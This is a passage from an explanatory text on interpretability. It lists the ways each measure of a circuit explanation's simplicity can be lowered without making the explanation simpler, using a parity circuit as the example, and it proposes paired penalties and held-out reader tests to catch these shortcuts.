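A measure can stop being informative once people or algorithms try to minimize it. Every measure in this field has at least one shortcut, a way to lower the score without simplifying the explanation, and parity is enough to demonstrate most of them.

| Measure | Shortcut | Effect on the parity explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes and edges | Draw a larger part as one node | Seven gates become one box |
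| Functional roles | Use vaguer labels | The list's two roles become one, "processes bits" |
| Depth | Replace steps with a list of cases | Depth falls from 3 to 2, but edges rise from 14 to 1,152 |
| Interaction order | Treat all inputs as one variable | The order falls to 1, but the variable has 256 values |
| Description and program length | Add a function to the library | The loop becomes `parity(bits)`, about 24 bits |
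| Proof length | Accept a weaker bound | No checks, and a guaranteed accuracy of 0 per cent |
| Simulatability | Put the answer in a label | Readers can ignore the gates |

Training can find such shortcuts without anyone intending it, as when the cross-layer transcoder turned a two-step circuit into a lookup table.

Training a network to have simple circuits can change the network itself, unlike searching for a simple description of a fixed network. Gao and colleagues' sparse models actually used fewer connections to perform their tasks, but in the sparsest ones some of the complexity seems to have moved from the edges into the nodes' activity.

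Many shortcuts lower one measure by raising another, so a search that penalizes both is less likely to select them. It should penalize depth together with description length, and the number of roles together with the length of their definitions.

Adding a function to the library is harder to catch because only the library gets longer. `parity(bits)` is one node with one role and a depth of one, and it is also short in bits. Researchers can count the library's length or fix its contents before the search begins, but they also need to know whether readers understand its functions. The safest check is to test readers only on the finished explanations, with questions the search has never used.
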